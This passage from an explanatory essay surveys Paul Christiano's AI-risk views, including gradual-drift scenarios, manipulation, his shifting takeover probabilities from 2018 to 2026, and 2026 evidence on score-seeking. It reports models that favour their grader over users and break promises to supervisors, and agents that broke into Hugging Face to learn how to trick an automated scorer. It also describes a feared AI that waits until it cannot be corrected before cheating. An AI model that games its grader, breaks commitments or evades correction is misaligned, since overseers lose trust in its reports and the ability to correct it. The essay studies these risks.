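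Christiano agreed that the catastrophic versions of Part I are cases of misaligned power-seeking. Without that, he saw a missed opportunity to do better, like the failings of an education system. His picture of gradual drift therefore depends on the same motives as his more violent scenarios. The drift may be slow, but something has to prevent people from reversing it, and he thought this would mainly be resistance from AI systems.

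One commenter raised a different objection to Part II, that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another. Similarly, every world leader could launch a coup at the same moment, but this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Another reader, returning to the essay, found it too vague about what the failing systems would do and which shocks would be beyond recovery. Christiano's comparison with a revolt helps explain how systems might act together without a formal agreement, but not how large a shock would have to be to prevent recovery.

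### Dangers other than misalignment

Christiano thought misalignment accounted for only about half of the risk from the early transition to AI. He also worried about manipulation, because people work out what they want partly by arguing with one another, and AI may produce much better rhetoric than any they have faced before. He thought this differed only in degree from the effects of the internet or the phone.

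A society could also come to want the wrong things without anyone trying to manipulate it. If AI does much of the thinking, humanity may settle on different values than it otherwise would have. Nobody outside that society could point out the mistake and let people try again, and the people who made it would be content with the result. Christiano said that if worlds with and without AI converged on different ideas of what is good, he would not know which was right and would find both scary.

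AI could help to start a war or cause one to escalate, even if other weapons did the killing. It might also speed up change so much that a nuclear war that would otherwise have been centuries away happened within a few years. Christiano was unsure whether to count this as an AI risk, since by the same reasoning nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought a civilisation run by AI would have to handle most later dangers of this kind. People would be safe only if some of those AI systems were working to protect human interests, so these dangers also depend partly on alignment.

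### Evidence of score-seeking in 2026

The warehouse AI was a thought experiment in 2021. In his talk, Christiano predicted that if such problems were real, researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) provided some. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

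A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as users and grader want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. The basic measure is how much more often the first copy uses single quotation marks:

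rate(grader prefers single, leadership double) − rate(grader prefers double, leadership single).

A positive result means that the model follows its grader's preferences over its users'. The experiment needs the two to conflict because a model that learns only what its grader likes may infer that users like the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with its grader more strongly as training went on, whether the opposing preference belonged to users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

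They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

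For the late model, 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This belief made the model much more honest, but behaviour that rests on it could change when the model thinks nobody is checking, as could the behaviour of Christiano's employee. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern.

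That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, more than stealing the answers. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, so a good score no longer meant real success, as in the warehouse example. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

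This evidence makes the start of Christiano's score-seeking route much more concrete, but it does not establish the rest. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short, simple tasks. Their method cannot distinguish a model that seeks good marks for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect another goal, so it cannot separate Christiano's two routes. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the agents came to behave as they did in training, or whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, and there was so much of it that they relied heavily on AI analysis that was often unreliable.

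Neither investigation found a system trying to take permanent control of its own evaluation. People also discovered the Hugging Face attack, whereas the system Christiano feared most would have learned to wait until nobody could correct it before cheating.

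## His probabilities from 2018 to 2026

Christiano has given many estimates of the danger from AI, but few of them measure the same thing. In this table, "powerful AI" means AI that can make human labour obsolete.

| Date | What he estimated | Period | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Size of the alignment problem relative to its actual size | None given | No competitive pressure | About a third |
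| August 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value from failed alignment | Whole future | None | 10% |
| 2021 | The same expected loss | Whole future | None | 10% or 20% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | Nearly all within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 46% |
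| April 2023 | Takeover by systems that humans build | Until human mental work is basically obsolete | No effort to prevent it | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated | Maybe 20% |
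| November 2026 | AI takeover | Probably three years | Developers build AI as fast as they can | "Coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |

Christiano was far more alarmed in 2026 than in 2023, though his 46% from 2023 and his 4% from September 2026 measure different things. The 46% covers every kind of permanent damage in the decade after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is, while the 4% covers only one kind of event in the twelve months following his estimate.

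### A loss of about a tenth

The 2018 number comes from the interview in which Christiano imagined AI with the abilities of a crow. It measures how much competition adds to the problem, not the chance of catastrophe. He thought the problem might be a third as large without competition, but would remain because people would still deploy AI early to have nicer things next year. He was most uncertain about how hard alignment is, then about how people would behave, including how much they would invest in safety and whether they could reach agreements.

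On 13 August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation. He called this "kind of a random number", though he was confident that it was below 50% and thought it would be above 10% if AI came soon. The figure covered only failures of intent alignment, so it left out most of what people normally worry about.

His number was low partly because he thought very few problems can be this bad. If a hundred separate problems each removed a tenth of the future's value, only 0.9^100 of it would remain, or about one part in 38,000. He therefore wanted strong arguments before accepting that any particular problem was so destructive, and he did not find the arguments about AI strong enough to justify very high probabilities.

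He also counted several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no real problem, or people might cope with it by trial and error. Researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might simply decline to build AI that would destroy everything they value. He gave two-to-one odds that a non-trivial problem exists and at least a one-in-three chance of a full solution on paper. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the other two safeguards has an even chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is then

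2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, or about 11%.

Christiano did not do this calculation, and he pointed out that the safeguards are not independent. A civilisation too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate. But a little success in each area might add up to enough. The example only shows how someone can think a catastrophe quite possible at every step and still put the overall probability near 10%.

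### From expected loss to the chance of takeover

Two years later, Christiano gave Filan his figure of 10% or 20%. Filan asked whether it assumed that alignment fails, and Christiano said it did not. If people "mess up alignment maximally", he expected a loss close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth.

This is the same measure he used in 2019, so the two figures can be compared directly. The top of the range had doubled, and the response to COVID-19 had made him more pessimistic in the meantime. But in 2019 he warned that his numbers varied more from day to day than his views did. The rise may reflect a real change in his views, but it is too small to be strong evidence of one.

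To turn an expected loss into a chance of takeover, we also need to know how much of the future's value a takeover would destroy:

chance of takeover = expected loss ÷ share of value destroyed by takeover.

If a takeover would destroy nearly all of the future's value, an expected loss of 10% to 20% implies a 10% to 20% chance of takeover. But Christiano said later in the interview that a future chosen by AI systems might be "half as good" as one chosen by humans. A takeover would then destroy only half the value, and the same expected loss would imply a 20% to 40% chance. Both conversions are illustrative and leave out any losses from alignment failures that don't lead to a takeover.

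The "half as good" remark seems to conflict with his estimate of a nearly total loss. Both could hold if the nearly total loss referred to the worst possible failure of alignment and "half as good" was an average over the kinds of AI that might take over. He was also morally uncertain about how much value a future shaped by AI systems would have. He considered that value close enough to zero that he wanted to work on alignment, and close enough to one that he definitely did not want humanity to go extinct and leave nothing behind. If someone persuaded him that it was higher, he would at some point switch to other risks from AI. He thought this was one of the uncertainties he was least likely to resolve.

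### The breakdown of April 2023

In April 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for takeover, death and lasting damage. He did so partly because people had misinterpreted some numbers he had given on a podcast. His estimates overlap, because a takeover need not kill anyone and people may die without one. They fit together like this:

| Outcome | Chance | Part in which most humans die within 10 years |
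|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 9% |
| Other irreversible damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | None |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

Christiano's 22% for takeover consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for cases in which those systems do not take over but build even smarter ones, and a takeover follows later. He thought most people would survive in about half of the takeovers, mainly because the AI systems might care a little about humans.

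The 9% includes the disasters that come from the world changing faster. In 2021, he had been unsure whether to count these as AI risks. He now said he would not call them "from AI", but doubted many people would find the distinction comforting.

The total of 46% is more than twice the top of his 2021 range, but most of the difference comes from asking a broader question. A 22% chance of takeover gives an expected loss of 11% if takeover destroys half the future's value and 22% if it destroys all of it, which is nearly the same as the 10% to 20% he gave Filan. In 2019 he had set aside the danger from AI systems built by other AI systems, as a problem for the first systems to solve. The 15% chance of takeover by human-built systems alone gives an expected loss of 7.5% to 15%, which still overlaps with the earlier range.

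Christiano also counted risks other than misalignment in 2021, when he attributed about half of the risk in the early transition to misalignment. In 2023, takeover made up 22 of the 46 percentage points in his wider total, again about half.

Christiano asked readers to treat these numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, without having learned anything. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. One commenter gave takeover a similar 24%, but thought the agreement mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. The commenter also thought the world was too robust for causes other than takeover to do so much damage. Christiano replied that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other lasting failures, because nothing outside civilisation would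 put civilisation back on course.

### "50-50" and 95%

Press coverage in 2023 mostly concerned two other numbers. In April, Christiano told the Bankless podcast that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and that the overall chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level might be up to 50-50. Bove (2023) used the lower figure in the headline, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. The article quoted the 50-50 figure immediately after introducing a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario", without explaining that "doom" might include anything other than a takeover.

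Christiano's written breakdown suggests he thought takeover was less likely than not, though a reader could easily have concluded that he gave it even odds. The 10% to 20% is close to his 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover. The 50-50 is close to his 46% for irreversible damage of any kind, and he gave takeover itself less than half that probability.

He did put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In the discussion below his post, he first compared this with his 22%, then corrected himself and said it applied to systems built by humans, for which his ordinary estimate was 15%. By that account, he expected people's efforts to remove around two thirds of the risk. If nobody ever made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80% or 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He was not sure that "no effort" was a coherent situation,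 since a company that wants to sell a good product already has some reason to make it behave.

He was responding to a commenter who thought disaster was at least 95% likely if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. The commenter expected advanced AI to be easier to build than to align, and thought that within a few years a small team might be able to create superintelligence in secret, without realising how much harder it would be to control. The commenter thought preventing this would take massive and draconian measures, and did not expect governments to adopt them.

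Christiano thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious the problem of takeover would be, and arguments that takeover was a strong default had not persuaded him. He had no more sympathy for people who were confident there was no problem. But he said someone who was sure the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

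Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than their two numbers suggest, because the numbers rest on different assumptions. The commenter later explained that the 95% was conditional on whatever measures people tried proving insufficient, which makes disaster very likely almost by definition. Christiano's 50% was conditional on nobody trying, which leaves open the possibility that alignment is easy. They really disagreed about how hard the problem is. Christiano's offer to double his figures suggests that he would have put takeover at about 44% if he had accepted the commenter's view of the difficulty.

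### Loss of control within a few years

In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were all-things-considered estimates, so they already allowed for attempts at prevention. He again described them as a way of saying roughly how big he thought the problem was, and made no claim to have a model behind them. If the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two is

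(15% − 4%) ÷ (100% − 4%) ≈ 11.5%,

or about 6% a year. He therefore expected the yearly danger to rise.

The 15% matches his 2023 figure for takeover by systems that humans build, but the earlier one had no deadline. He now expected as much risk in three years as he had once expected over the whole period before AI made human mental work obsolete. The new figure does not show whether his total had risen, because it leaves out any risk after September 2029.

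His earlier forecasts imply much less risk by that date. In 2021 he gave at most a 10% chance that AI would transform most work by 2031. If takeover requires AI at least that capable, then even with a 50% chance of takeover after it arrives, the risk by 2031 would have been at most 5%. This comparison is rough because it combines numbers from different years, but the 15% seems to reflect a real change in his view, mostly about timing.

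Two months later, Patel asked him specifically about the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity. His answer, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", made headlines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treated it as an estimate of about 10%. Christiano's words also allow a lower estimate, though 10% is a natural reading. If closeness is measured by ratio, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so even September's 4% is "more like" 10%.

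His opening Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 10 November is better evidence that his estimate had risen. According to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Christiano saw "maybe 20 percent" risk that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, whether they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. This covers more than loss of control, so we should expect a figure somewhat above 4%. But if his estimate for loss of control had stayed at 4%, the other 16 points would have to come from AI disrupting most people's lives without taking over, which seems a lot.

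In the same lecture he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Reports differ on the time frame. Wilkins gave it as the next year or so, but the quoted sentence contains no date. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gave it as three years and stressed that the estimate assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. Constantin also reported that Christiano described a high risk within three years in the lecture, so three years is more likely to be right.

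He had given the same odds in 2023 for a world in which nobody tried to prevent takeover. The conditions differ, since developers in a hurry might still do some safety work. But the matching odds suggest that he had changed his mind less about how dangerous unrestrained development would be than about how soon the danger would come.

In the lecture's most quoted line, which contains no number, Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported this without a time limit, while Wilkins described AI accidents becoming the most likely cause of death within months. As quoted, the line means only that an AI accident is more likely than any other single cause of death over the rest of a listener's life, which could be true even if most of the audience eventually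 died of something else.

Wilkins also thought that Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board undermined his warning. Christiano had said in September that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. His numbers are at least consistent with that explanation, because he thought the risk depended heavily on what developers did and that they could do a lot to improve the situation on their own.

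### What moved him

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presented the September statement as a change of mind by someone who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. This is fair about his expectation of gradual development, but it overstates his confidence that AI would be made safe. Three years earlier he had put the chance of irreversible damage at nearly one half.

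Christiano himself gave two reasons in September: the recent growth in AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. The first concerned how soon companies might automate AI research. The second concerned how they train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He now thought public evidence from recent incidents had shown that the danger of score-seeking was more than theoretical.

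By November Christiano had more evidence about AI capabilities. Constantin reported that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In Toronto he said the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely, who had seen roughly what they might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

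He had also become worried that companies would not be able to slow down when necessary. He told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He also doubted that the companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong. This weakens one of the protections against disaster he had counted on in 2019, that people would choose not to build something that would destroy what they value.

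His view of the technical problem also became more definite. In 2019 he gave only two-to-one odds that a non-trivial problem existed, and in 2023 he still had very little idea how serious it would be. In September 2026 he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He gave no percentage, but this conditional prediction is much firmer than anything he had told Filan.

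In 2019, he told AI Impacts that his views would shift if, for example, an AI behaved nicely to gain people's trust and betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not go that far, since they seemed mostly to be pursuing better scores. Their behaviour supports his concern about training for reward more directly than it supports the idea that AI systems are already waiting for a chance to take over.
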